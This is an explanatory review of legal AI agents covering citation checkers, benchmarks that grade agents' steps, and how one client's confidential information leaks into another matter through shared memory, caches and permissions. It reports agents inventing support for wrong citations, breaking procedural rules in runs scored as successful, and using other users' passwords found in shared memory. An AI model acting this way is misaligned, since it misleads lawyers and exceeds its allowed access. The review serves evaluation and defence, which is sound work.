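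In one of Verma's examples, a court had quoted a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly asserted that the page "explicitly says" something about context. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation referred to text that was not there, so a lawyer who relied on the explanation would have been misled about both the citation and the page's contents.

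In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a quotation, the quoted words did not appear on that page. A plain text search would catch most of these errors if it allowed for brackets and marked omissions in the quotations.

Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of citations to the wrong page of a court opinion and wrongly flagged 13.1% of valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and wrongly flagged 4.1%. Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it covered the right topic. With this instruction, GPT-5.4 caught 73.2% and wrongly flagged 19.5%, while Opus 4.6 caught 51.5% and wrongly flagged 5.1%. Verma concludes that the instruction made the models flag more citations in general but did not make them better at telling good citations from bad. That fits most of the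 results, but Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the bad citations while wrongly flagging only one point more of the valid ones, which looks like a real improvement.

Some of the altered citations may have been acceptable, because another page of the same decision can support the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The true recall may therefore be somewhat higher than measured.

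Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested newer but inexpensive models, including GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cited a case, along with several holdings (statements of what a case decided). The model had to choose the holding that the passage cited the case for. Demir removed the correct holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, so the right answer to those was "none". Six models that generate text still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of them. An agent that did the same would cite the closest available authority for a claim when it should report that it had found none.

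Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious of them, Jev, chose a holding in 30% of the questions where none was correct. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, compared with less than 8% for each text-generating model. Accepting the best text-generating model's answer only when a decision model agreed, with disagreements sent to a person for review, halved its wrong citations. The text-generating models ran with little or no reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

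### What a flag means when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are bad. The researchers chose a high share so that there would be enough errors to count, but a brief from a careful firm should contain far fewer. A flagged citation in such a brief is therefore more likely to be a false alarm than one in LePhantomCite, even if the checker works equally well on both.

Suppose a checker catches 84% of bad citations, close to the GPT-5 agent's recall, and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. That error rate is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's in Verma's test, where it wrongly flagged 11% of valid citations in court opinions. The table shows how this checker would handle 1,000 citations.

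| | 25% are bad | 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 250 | 20 |
| Bad citations caught | 210 | 17 |
| Bad citations missed | 40 | 3 |
| Good citations wrongly flagged | 75 | 98 |
| Precision | 74% | 15% |

With 250 bad citations, the checker raises 285 flags, of which 210 are correct. With 20, it raises about 115 flags, of which only 17 are correct. False alarms rise from 75 to about 98 because there are more good citations to flag by mistake.

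A precision of 15% may be acceptable. In a brief with 20 citations, of which 2% are bad on average, this checker would raise two or three flags, and the associate could open those cases in half an hour. If errors are independent, about 33% of such briefs contain at least one bad citation before the check. That falls to about 6% if someone corrects every real error that the checker flags.

The bigger danger is that when six out of seven flags are false, an associate in a hurry may start to dismiss them, much as the associate in *Cork v Smith* sent the letter despite repeated reminders to check. A firm can reduce this risk by showing the reason for each flag, so that lawyers know to search Westlaw when the flag says "not found in CourtListener" and to read the case when it says "quotation not in the opinion".

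Demir proposes weighing the two kinds of error by counting each wrong citation as equal to some number of needless reviews. In the example with 2% bad citations, the checker causes 98 needless reviews and catches 17 errors, so it is worth using if one bad citation harms the firm more than about six needless reviews do. Demir knows of no measured value for this ratio in legal research and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. For a court filing, the ratio must be well above 10, given the fines and referrals that have followed a single brief. It could be lower for an internal memo that a senior lawyer will check anyway.

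### Commercial citation checkers

Many companies now sell software that performs some or all of these steps. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's overview for lawyers, lists seven products, some free and one priced from $19.99 per document. The products differ mainly in how much they do beyond the database lookup.

LawDroid CiteCheck AI extracts citations with OpenAI's models, looks them up in CourtListener and requires 80% similarity to the database entry, according to LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025). In the reviewer's trial, it caught the fake citations but also marked some real ones as invalid. One was only 71.7% similar because it abbreviated the defendant's name to "U.S. Dep't of Justice", while the database had "United States Department of Justice". The reviewer preferred these false alarms to missed errors. But the abbreviation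 is standard in American legal writing, so a checker that can't recognise it will make lawyers look up many valid citations.

BriefCatch RealityCheck goes further. According to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026), it first checks the reference, court and case name against legal databases without using AI. An AI model then assesses whether the quotation appears in the opinion and whether the opinion supports the claim. The lawyer sees a green, yellow or red label with an explanation. This division is sensible because a database can settle whether a case exists, and a model is needed only for the harder judgements. Verma's results suggest that lawyers should be most careful with green labels that rest on the model's reading.

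Clearbrief instead checks support with AI that does not generate text, so it cannot invent a rationale. It gives a low score when the source seems not to match the claim. Its maker also says that it links Westlaw's own citation numbers to Clearbrief's case database, according to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). That would address the coverage gap that caused so many false alarms in LePhantomCite. However, a score based on similar meaning could still be high when a brief cites the wrong page of the right case, because the topic is the same.

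Filevine's checker looks for invented citations, altered quotations and misdescribed cases, and a companion tool checks whether later courts have undercut a particular passage. Filevine's chief executive told Ambrogi that it performs at least as well as the leading citators. Georgia Tech has released a free alternative, Mellea-LRC, whose code anyone can inspect. The team tried it on 26 real court filings with false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document, according to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), which gives no accuracy figures.

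There seems to be no independent, scored comparison of these checkers. The Stanford study tested research products instead, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) criticises people who still use the study's results against vendors.

Black advises firms to ask vendors about accuracy, which case-law databases a product uses, where it stores documents and whether it trains AI on them. Marlow Pike should also ask what share of each type of error the product catches (its recall) and what share of sound citations it wrongly flags, including those found only on Westlaw or Lexis. A precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test citations were bad. The firm could run its own trial by altering some citations in old briefs that its lawyers have already checked and counting how many of the altered ones the product catches.

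It should run the supplier's motion through the same check. Black reports that in *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appellate judge criticised a lawyer for not telling the court about false citations in the opponent's brief. The judge said that anyone who had read the brief and looked at the cases would have realised it was their responsibility too.

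## Finding errors in the steps behind an agent's answer

A citation check covers the finished brief, so it can miss errors in the steps that produced it. Suppose Marlow Pike's agent again calculates a deadline from an outdated version of the court's rules, but this time the current version allows the same number of days. The calendar date is right, so anyone who checks it will approve it. But the agent will still use the old rules for the next brief, and that deadline may be wrong.

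In law, a correct conclusion may fail on appeal if it rests on the wrong legal basis. *LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from China. A man learns that he is not a child's father and asks whether he can reclaim the child support he has paid. A model correctly answered yes, but it relied on Article 985 of the Civil Code because the words "unjust enrichment" seemed to match. The researchers give Article 122 as the correct basis, so a grader who checked only for a "yes" would have missed the error.

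In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what grading only the reply misses at a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi took correct runs and changed one step in each, for example by issuing a refund without checking that the customer was entitled to it. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It still caught only 18% of the false promises that Mohammadi had added to replies, so reading the steps does not replace checking the answer.

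Other tests outside law suggest that agents often break rules in runs that count as successful. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tested retail and airline agents and found that about 27% of GPT-5's successful runs broke at least one requirement, as did more than three-quarters of a Mistral model's. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score broke procedural rules. Some of these violations were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which need not change the outcome.

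### The errors that LexAgentHallu looks for

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies step-by-step grading to legal agents. Its test, released in September 2026, has 3,414 questions on Chinese law, taken from five existing test sets and recent national judicial exams. Of these, 1,872 have a fixed answer, such as multiple-choice questions, and the other 1,542 ask for written analysis or advice.

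The researchers sort errors into two layers, one for the substance of the law and one for the agent's own procedure. A mistake about court procedure, such as a wrong appeal deadline, belongs to the first layer, so "legal error" and "process error" are clearer names for the two. The layers contain seven categories and 27 subclasses.

| Layer | Category | Subclasses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Authority | 4 | Citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles |
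| Legal | Doctrine | 6 | Calling a contract voidable when it is void |
| Legal | Procedural law | 5 | Allowing 10 days for a civil appeal instead of 15 |
| Legal | Application to the facts | 4 | Mentioning a divorce agreement that is not in the facts |
| Process | Planning and reasoning | 5 | Choosing a criminal charge before reading all the facts |
| Process | Memory | 1 | Changing a name or an amount given earlier |
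| Process | Tools and their results | 2 | Misreading the year 2018 in a search result as 2008 |

Each question has a checklist for the 19 legal subclasses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted it from the verified answer, and legal experts reviewed it. In the example the researchers gave Claude to follow, a salesman signs a 1 million yuan contract, although his company lets him sign only up to 500,000. He uses the company's seal, and the client has confirmed his position with the company's finance department. The contract binds the company because the client reasonably believed he had authority. The checklist requires Article 172 and warns against Article 171, which covers ordinary unauthorised agency. It lists the facts the answer must use, including the seal, and marks court jurisdiction as irrelevant.

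An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's work, then reads the whole trajectory seven times, once for each category, with separate instructions each time. For each subclass, it answers yes or no, quotes the faulty passage and names the step where the error began.

### Frequency and density

Let h(r,s) be 1 if run r contains an error of subclass s, and 0 if it does not. With N runs, the *hallucination frequency* is the share of runs with at least one error:

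HF = (1/N) × Σ_r 1[Σ_s h(r,s) ≥ 1]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Hallucination density* is the share of the applicable subclasses in which a run went wrong, averaged over all runs. If n(r) is the number of subclasses that apply to run r, then:

HD = (1/N) × Σ_r [Σ_s h(r,s) ÷ n(r)]

The researchers calculate density separately for each layer. Suppose 16 legal subclasses apply to each of two runs. The first run's only error is citing the wrong paragraph of a statute. The second invents a statute, misses a deadline, confuses the parties and makes five more kinds of error. Both runs contain errors, so the frequency is 100%, but their densities are 1/16 (about 6%) and 8/16 (50%).

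Neither measure counts repeated errors in the same subclass, so a run that invents five statutes gets the same score as a run that invents one.

### Results for 18 configurations

An agent framework is the software that controls when a model plans, calls tools and answers. Zhou and colleagues combined each of three frameworks with five models. In ReAct, the model writes a short thought before each tool call and makes no overall plan. In Plan-and-Execute, the model first writes a list of steps, as Marlow Pike's agent does.

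LawThinker, the framework by Yang and colleagues, adds a check after every search. The same model, given separate instructions, judges whether the law it found is accurate, fits the facts and follows the required procedure. The last three configurations used LRAS, a family of small legal research models with only a search tool.

The table shows six of the 18 configurations.

| Configuration | Any error | Legal error | Process error | Legal density | Process density |
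|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReAct | 89.0% | 87.9% | 61.7% | 27.9% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | 90.9% | 90.3% | 60.1% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4, LawThinker | 90.9% | 90.0% | 46.2% | 27.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ReAct | 95.7% | 94.4% | 82.3% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LawThinker | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 35.5% | 47.0% |
| LRAS, largest model | 91.1% | 90.9% | 58.0% | 31.1% | 23.1% |

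Gemini 3.1 Pro with ReAct had the lowest overall error frequency, 89.0%, and GPT-5.4 with LawThinker had the lowest frequency of process errors, 46.2%. The overall frequency did little to distinguish the configurations because nearly every run contained some error. For GPT-5.4, it was 90.9% with both ReAct and LawThinker, although the model made far fewer process errors with LawThinker.

The researchers conclude that LawThinker is good at suppressing process errors, but that conclusion depends heavily on the results with GPT-5.4. The other four models all made process errors more often under LawThinker than under ReAct. LawThinker is more demanding for a model, and the smallest one did particularly badly with it. The version tested also lacked the original's memory tools, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

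Zhou and colleagues then looked only at runs in which the agent had answered a closed question correctly. On average, 68% of these runs still contained a legal error and 37% contained a process error. Across configurations, the share with legal errors ranged from 61% to 78%, and the share with process errors from 7% to 85%. For the LRAS models, the share with process errors was at most 10%. LRAS agents have only one search tool, so they have fewer ways to misuse tools than agents in the other frameworks, which have 14.

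### Errors that occur together

Some kinds of error tend to appear in the same run. The researchers measured this with *lift*, which compares how often two errors occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

Lift(s,t) = P(s and t) ÷ (P(s) × P(t))

Wrong time limits and wrong routes of appeal had a lift of 2.82, where 1 means the errors are unrelated. If each error appeared in 10% of runs, both would appear in 1% of runs by chance, but in 2.82% at this lift.

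Zhou and colleagues suggest that both errors stem from the agent's poor grasp of procedure. The choice of questions could also produce part of the effect. If both errors could arise only in the same third of the questions, the lift over all questions would be 3 even if the errors were unrelated within that third. Time limits were relevant to a broad range of questions in this test, so the choice of questions probably doesn't account for the whole figure. Either way, a reviewer at Marlow Pike who finds a wrong deadline has good reason to check the rest of the procedural advice.

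### What the 89% means

The researchers made the closed questions hard on purpose. They ran each candidate question four times on each of six models, most of them small, and kept it only if all 24 runs failed. If each model had a 10% chance of answering a question correctly in each run, and the runs were independent, the question would have an 8% chance of staying in the test. The 89% is therefore not an error rate for ordinary legal work.

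Hard questions only partly explain the high error rate, because the open questions did not go through this filter. The researchers chose many of them for quality. Almost every run on one open task, writing a court's analysis and ruling, contained a legal error, compared with 82% of runs on questions of legal knowledge. The written analyses are longer, which probably explains part of the gap.

The filter may also have kept questions with a wrong answer key, since a model that answered such a question correctly would have been marked wrong. Experts checked the answers against legal sources, but two people did all the annotation in 170 to 250 hours, a combined three to four and a half minutes per question.

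The judge makes mistakes too. Three qualified legal experts labelled 1,395 of its decisions, and the judge agreed with them 86.9% of the time, compared with 95.1% agreement among the experts themselves. The appendix does not name the judge model or separate its false alarms from its misses. That split matters because the measure counts any error. If 15 legal subclasses apply to a run and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, a run with no errors has a 54% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95^15).

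False alarms can't account for all the errors the judge flagged. Legal density was at least 25.8% in every configuration. The judge and the experts disagreed on 13.1% of the labelled decisions. Even if all of those were false alarms, nearly 13% of the applicable subclasses would still contain a real error, or about two per run. This assumes that the labelled decisions are typical of the rest.

The finding that 68% of correct answers contained a legal error is less reliable, because false alarms matter most in runs with few real errors. The researchers interpret the narrow range, from 61% to 78%, as a sign that better models and frameworks do little to prevent legal errors, but a judge that flags many sound runs would produce a similar pattern. The correct answers may also include more lucky guesses than usual, because the researchers chose questions that other models had answered incorrectly.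 The figures for process errors look more reliable, because the judge found these errors in only 7% to 10% of the correct LRAS runs and so cannot be flagging them indiscriminately.

Finding the step where an error began is harder still. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this task using 693 runs from general agents. The best model found the responsible step in 41.1% of the faulty runs, and human annotators initially agreed on it in 77.9%. The researchers had removed runs on which four models agreed, so these were difficult cases. They also counted a run as faulty only if its final answer was wrong, which excludes right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The LexAgentHallu appendix doesn't report how often its judge identifies the correct step.

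### Whether a minor slip should count like an invented case

LexAgentHallu gives every subclass of error a weight of 1, so a minor tool error adds as much to the score as an invented statute. An agent commits a tool error if it searches for a statute by description when it already knows the article number, or if it repeats an identical search. Either error may waste a few seconds.

Small slips are worth recording because developers need to know about them and the same slip can have very different consequences. An agent that reads only the first of five search results may miss nothing important, or may miss the statute that decides the case. But a law firm choosing between two agents needs to know how often each invents authorities or misses deadlines, and a single total doesn't show that. *PLawBench* (2026), one of the test sets that supplied the open questions, bases its grading on levels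 of legal risk. Marlow Pike would learn more from separate rates for the most harmful subclasses than from the 89%.

The firm would also need to allow for differences between legal systems, because the questions and checklists follow Chinese law. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge leaving out errors specific to systems built on precedent, such as treating a persuasive decision as binding. The test covers only agents working alone. Its tools search, check and prepare documents, so an agent could not mistakenly send an email or change a calendar. The memory category covers only what an agent forgets or distorts within one run.

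### A US test that grades the answer

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately ignore an agent's steps in *Legal Research Bench* because different routes can lead to the same answer. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 questions on US law, which took about four hours' work per question. In one question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers that break down, and their manufacturer goes bankrupt. The company asks whether it can stop paying the finance company that owns the trailers, and the correct answer is that it cannot.

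An agent can search the web and CourtListener for up to three hours. Its answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist and every source it cites is valid. The checklists average 9.4 items. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the trailer question because it missed one required point, although it cited eight genuine authorities. Kimi K2.6 covered every point but failed because it cited nothing.

Opus 4.8 had the best overall result, with 42.9% of its answers passing, although it earned 85.4% of the available points. Without tools, its pass rate fell to 8.7%. By 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8% on a 208-question subset, and four other models were within one point of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest overall error frequency in LexAgentHallu, scored 20.7% and ranked 67th of 91. The LexAgentHallu results are therefore a poor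 guide to the best agents now available.

The grading in the US test is easier to trust. Its judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of checklist items, compared with 83.4% for the lawyers themselves. The judge wrongly passed an item in 5.6% of its decisions and wrongly failed one in 7.0%, so the published pass rates are probably slightly too low.

Across all 13 models in the US test, 27.2% of runs passed, and another 4.3% met every item on the checklist but cited an invalid source. So about one in seven otherwise complete answers had a bad source. That is far below the 68% in LexAgentHallu, but the two figures measure different things, since the US test does not check for errors in an agent's intermediate reasoning. The rate of "right answer, wrong reason" therefore depends strongly on what the grader counts as a wrong reason.

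Strict pass marks can also make good work look poor. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which agents produce legal documents from a set of files. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 27.1% of the tasks. If a task had 35 independent requirements, a model that met each one 96.3% of the time would complete about 27% of such tasks perfectly. The pass rate also doesn't show whether a missed requirement was minor, such as a heading, or serious, such as the limitation period, which a partner would want to know.

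Grading the answer can catch many of the important errors in a brief, because a brief has to state its authorities and reasons. In the child support example, a checklist that required Article 122 would have caught the error without anyone checking the steps. But a brief does not show which folders the agent opened or which version of the court's rules it used for the deadline. Marlow Pike would have to look for those in the trajectory, so it needs to keep the trajectory of every run.

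## How one client's information reaches another client's work

The trajectory of a run would show whether Marlow Pike's agent had opened the Matter B file while it worked on Matter A. That file might contain a note in which the supplier's finance director says the supplier would pay the manufacturer $2 million to settle. If the manufacturer's lawyers saw the figure, they would have no reason to accept less.

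Four boundaries should keep one client's information out of another client's work. The outermost separates Marlow Pike from other law firms that use the same software vendor. The other three are inside the firm, between users, between matters, and between a single user's sessions. Cross-session leakage, or data bleed, occurs when information from one session appears in another where the agent is not allowed to use it.

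### Between firms that share a vendor

A leak through pooled retrieval can happen when a vendor keeps the memories of all its law firms in one database. For example, a lawyer on Matter B asks the agent to summarise the supplier's accounts, and the agent stores the settlement figure in memory. Weeks later, a lawyer at another firm, representing another unhappy customer of the supplier, asks what the supplier tends to pay. The database searches for notes with a similar meaning, and the first firm's note is the best match. Unless the software checks which firm owns the note, it passes the figure to the second firm's model.

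Vendors pool data to save money. *RedMem-Store* (2026), on the memory system of the social network RedNote, compares pooled storage with a separate collection for each user. Each separate collection needs its own indexes and logs. A pooled collection spreads that cost, but it mixes users' records and relies on a filter to tell them apart. RedNote has to manage memories for 400 million users, while a legal vendor has far fewer customers and so a much weaker reason to pool their data.

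A cache can cause the same leak without any search of memory. To save time, some systems store answers and reuse them when a similar question arrives. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026), a post on a personal blog, explains that this leak can happen when the cache files each answer under the question alone. Suppose a Matter B lawyer asks about the supplier's exposure to late-delivery claims, and the answer includes the $2 million. When a lawyer at another firm asks nearly the same question, the cache returns the stored answer. The model does not run, so telling it to keep secrets would not help. The post recommends filing each answer under the customer's identity as well. Marlow Pike would also need to file answers by matter number, or an associate on Matter A could receive the Matter B answer.

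### Between users of one agent

Lawyers at a firm may share one agent and its memory. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe how this kind of sharing can leak information in a research group. An agent learns one scientist's methods and writes them into a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent's answer reveals unpublished work. The leak happens without an attack, because the agent stores whatever improves its work and cannot tell which parts are safe to share.

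A model that receives another person's information does not always misuse it. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested this with passwords in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They put 763 past logins into one shared memory and distinguished three events: another user's password reaches the model, the agent uses it, and the other user's account changes. Other users' passwords reached the model for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, but with ordinary notes the agents used them in at most 3 of 60 runs.

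Misuse rose sharply when memory held only one password for an app, and that password belonged to someone else but was worded as the current user's record. Seven models then used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. When each note named the owner, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to 1, across paired runs that differed only in the name. Misuse largely returned when the notes named the wrong owner.

The legal equivalent would be a note at Marlow Pike that reads "settlement figure: $2 million" with no matter number. On Matter A, the model could easily take that for the manufacturer's own figure. The low rate of misuse with ordinary notes is less reassuring for law firms, because an agent has to submit a password to use it, which leaves a record, while a settlement figure can affect the agent's advice without appearing in it.

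### Between matters

Many leaks between matters start with file permissions. Suppose a paralegal moved from the Matter B team to the Matter A team before the firm built the wall, and nobody removed her access to the investor's folders. She would never look there herself, but if the agent searches everything she can open, a query with the supplier's name will match documents from both matters. *The hidden risks lurking beneath legal AI* (2026), a guest essay on Security Boulevard, advises firms to check who has access now rather than rely on who was supposed to have it years ago.

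Correct permissions on the original document may not protect a summary of it. *Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a bug in a memory system that used a language model to extract facts from users' notes. The system stored each new fact without an owner and treated facts without an owner as open to everyone. The developers caught the bug before it affected outside users and fixed it with one line of code. At Marlow Pike, the same bug would keep the finance director's note restricted but make a fact extracted from it, "supplier would settle for $2 million", available to the whole firm.

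Some results show no sign of the confidential information used to produce them. In an example from *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026), a finance agent uses customers' incomes to compile a list of 12,400 valuable customers. The marketing department isn't allowed to see incomes, but it can retrieve the list because the list doesn't contain them. A law firm's library of standard clauses can pass on confidential information in the same way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes such a library as a long-lived memory used for every later draft. If the investor's lawyers negotiate a $2 million cap on the supplier's late-delivery liabilities and the agent saves the clause as a template, the clause could appear in a draft for the manufacturer.

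Agents can also pass the figure to each other. Suppose the Matter A agent asks for a profile of the supplier from a company-research agent that worked for the Matter B team last month. The research agent's reply may include the $2 million even if the final profile omits it, so checking only the profile would miss the leak. Replacing messages with a shared memory may not help. In tests reported in *PiSAs* (2026), a hybrid memory that included a shared store roughly halved the messages between agents, but the store became a large source of leaks.

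### Between sessions of one user

Marlow Pike's general counsel enforces the wall between Matters A and B and may open both files. On Monday she asks the agent to list what the Matter B folders contain, and it saves the settlement figure in her notes. On Thursday the Matter A partner asks her whether the firm would be at risk if the manufacturer rejected an offer of $1.5 million. She has the agent draft a reply, and the draft mentions that the supplier would pay more. The agent used only her own notes, which were about documents she was allowed to read.

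A leak can also come from combining information from several sessions. Suppose the agent records in one session that the supplier has set aside $3 million for two disputes, and in another that $1 million of this is for a tax claim. Neither note contains the settlement figure, but together they suggest it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents 288 invented cases in which no single session contains the sensitive fact. A reviewer who approves memories one at a time could approve every note and miss the leak.

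### A formal definition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a definition that covers all four boundaries. Let x be the content that an agent sends out in a tool call or message, and D the set of destinations. L(x) is the set of sources that x came from, and R is the set of permitted pairs of source and destination. Cross-context leakage occurs when:

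∃ s ∈ L(x), ∃ s′ ∈ D : (s, s′) ∉ R

Content leaks when at least one of its sources is not permitted to flow to at least one of its destinations. Suppose the agent uses both the Matter A and Matter B files to write a paragraph in the manufacturer's brief. The flow from the Matter A file to the brief is in R, but the flow from the Matter B file is not, so the paragraph is a leak. The same paragraph would be allowed in a memo to the investor.

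It is difficult to identify which sources influenced an agent's output. Someone can trace a $2 million figure that appears in the brief, but if the agent only reads the figure and then advises the manufacturer to "hold out for a better offer", the text contains nothing to trace. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the sources would require tracking information through a neural network, which nobody can do reliably. A firm therefore has to assume that anything the model has read may have influenced what it writes.

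### Why permission to read is not enough

For the test to detect the leak, R also has to treat Matter A and Matter B as separate destinations. Ordinary access control records which people may open which files. If R contained only that information, the general counsel's agent would pass the test, because the settlement figure went from a file she may read to a draft on her own screen. An ethical wall therefore has to account for which client the agent is working for at that moment, as well as who is using it.

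Agents can weaken even ordinary access control. A firm may give the agent a login that opens every folder, then let an associate with much narrower access use the agent. If the associate asks about the supplier's finances, the agent can fetch documents the associate could not open. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Running each search with the associate's permissions would prevent this, but it would not have helped in the case of the general counsel.

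### The argument that agents break ethical walls

Harvey, the legal AI company, made the best-known version of this argument in March 2026. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) gives three reasons why walls built for people fail with agents. An agent chooses which documents to read. It keeps what it learns from one task to the next and, unlike a lawyer, does not recuse itself. It also works too fast to supervise, since a junior associate reviews perhaps 30 to 50 documents a day, while an agent can read hundreds in minutes.

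Harvey sells a product that it says will enforce these walls, so it benefits if firms accept the argument. The point about memory is the most convincing, because document permissions do not cover what an agent remembers from the documents. The point about choosing what to read depends on how well the firm maintains its permissions. If the paralegal's access were correct, the agent's search would find nothing in Matter B, whoever chose the query. An agent's speed makes poorly maintained permissions more dangerous, since a mistake that no person would have noticed for years could affect the agent's first search.

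Pereyra also considers the wall breached as soon as the agent reads a restricted document, even if no lawyer sees the result. By contrast, the definition from Siu and colleagues requires information to reach a forbidden destination. Pereyra cites no court decision for the stricter view, but it is the safer rule for a firm because the firm could not prove that the document had no effect on the agent's work.

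Intapp makes conflict-checking software that, according to Pereyra, most of the 200 largest American firms use. It puts more of the blame on gaps between systems. According to Intapp's *The three hidden gaps in your ethical walls*, a firm may build a wall in its practice management software but forget to build one in its document store. An agent that searches both will then find the file in the document store. Agents may also begin work on a new matter before the wall is in place, and some tools keep no record of the searches they block. Intapp recommends that firms test for these gaps by giving an agent a matter it should not be able to see. The gaps are plausible, but Intapp sells ethical walls, and it calls the problem "not hypothetical" without describing an incident. The insurance claims it mentions concern AI in general.

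Bhattarai and Vu, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and write about scientific research, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. A language model processes its instructions and everything it retrieves as one stream of text, so training it to respect a boundary can reduce mistakes but cannot rule them out. Bhattarai and Vu want ordinary software outside the model to label each piece of information and check every transfer. They are promoting their own design, but they have no product to sell to law firms. Their example labels, which range from untrusted to confidential, would not be enough for Marlow Pike, because both matters are confidential and no information may pass between them.

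### Keeping the figure away from the model

The simplest remedy is to store each client's information separately. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study called MemLeak, which traced leaks between invented users to pooled retrieval. Splitting the store by user blocked the leaks, as did filtering by owner and checking the owner of each retrieved item. When So and colleagues tried 54 ways of storing and retrieving the passwords in their study, only splitting the store by user removed all exposure.

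A separate memory store for each user would not protect Marlow Pike from the general counsel's leak, so the firm would need one for each matter. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorting memories into fixed subject areas reduced leakage across unrelated contexts in six of seven models, which is some evidence that dividing one user's memory helps. That study reorganised what the model saw but did not block access to any of it. Even blocking access between stores would not prevent a leak if someone filed the finance director's note under the wrong matter.

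Ownership filters take fewer resources, but they depend on every item having a correct and sufficiently narrow label. A missing owner label caused the bug in *Entity-Collision*. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant for the finance agents. If all these agents work for the same company, a filter that checks only the owning company won't block the notes. Similarly, a legal vendor's filter that checked only the firm would keep rival firms' information separate, but an agent working on Matter A could still retrieve information from Matter B. The tianpan.co post rejects filtering after retrieval, whereas MemLeak found that a check on the retrieved items could work. Both can be right if the later check works only when nothing copies or caches the results first.

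For each calculated result, Sangaraju and Vissa store a list of every data column used to produce it. The software releases the result only to someone with permission for all of those columns. In their experiments, this preserved about 82% of the reuse that made a shared memory worthwhile, but it stopped the leaks only once the lists were 75% to 90% complete. The method also misses a confidential fact that has entered the data under another name, such as a "likely to settle" score based on the $2 million.

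Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, puts the check at the last moment before the model reads anything. Each item F in memory carries an audience, Aud(F), made up of the people present when the agent recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation, the software gives the model the item only when:

V ⊆ Aud(F)

An item can enter a conversation only if everyone in the conversation already belongs to the item's audience. The settlement figure's audience is the Matter B team, so the figure stays out of any conversation that includes the associate on Matter A. In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model. Liu points out that this result follows from the rule, so it shows that the software applied the rule but provides little evidence about real attacks.

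The rule would not stop the general counsel's leak either. When she works alone, V contains only her, and she belongs to the audience of both files. A firm could fix this by having the rule compare matters instead of people. The figure's audience would then be Matter B, the current conversation would belong to Matter A, and the check would fail, as it should. Summaries would still be a problem. If a summary draws on several conversations and nobody knows which conversation each fact came from, Liu's system withholds all of it from everyone except the agent's owner, which is safe but withholds more than necessary.

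A language model can also do the checking. In *HEAMS* (2026), a model examined each retrieved memory and passed on sensitive information only if the task clearly needed it. This greatly reduced leakage and made the agent only a little less helpful. However, need is the wrong test for an ethical wall, because the firm must withhold the supplier's settlement figure from the manufacturer's lawyers even though few facts would be more useful to them.

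### Refusals and logs

When it is unclear whether a document belongs to the current matter, document systems often grant access and record it for later review, according to Pereyra. That may be tolerable when the user is a person, who would notice the wrong client's name and close the file. An agent should skip the document and report the uncertainty, even if its work is then less complete.

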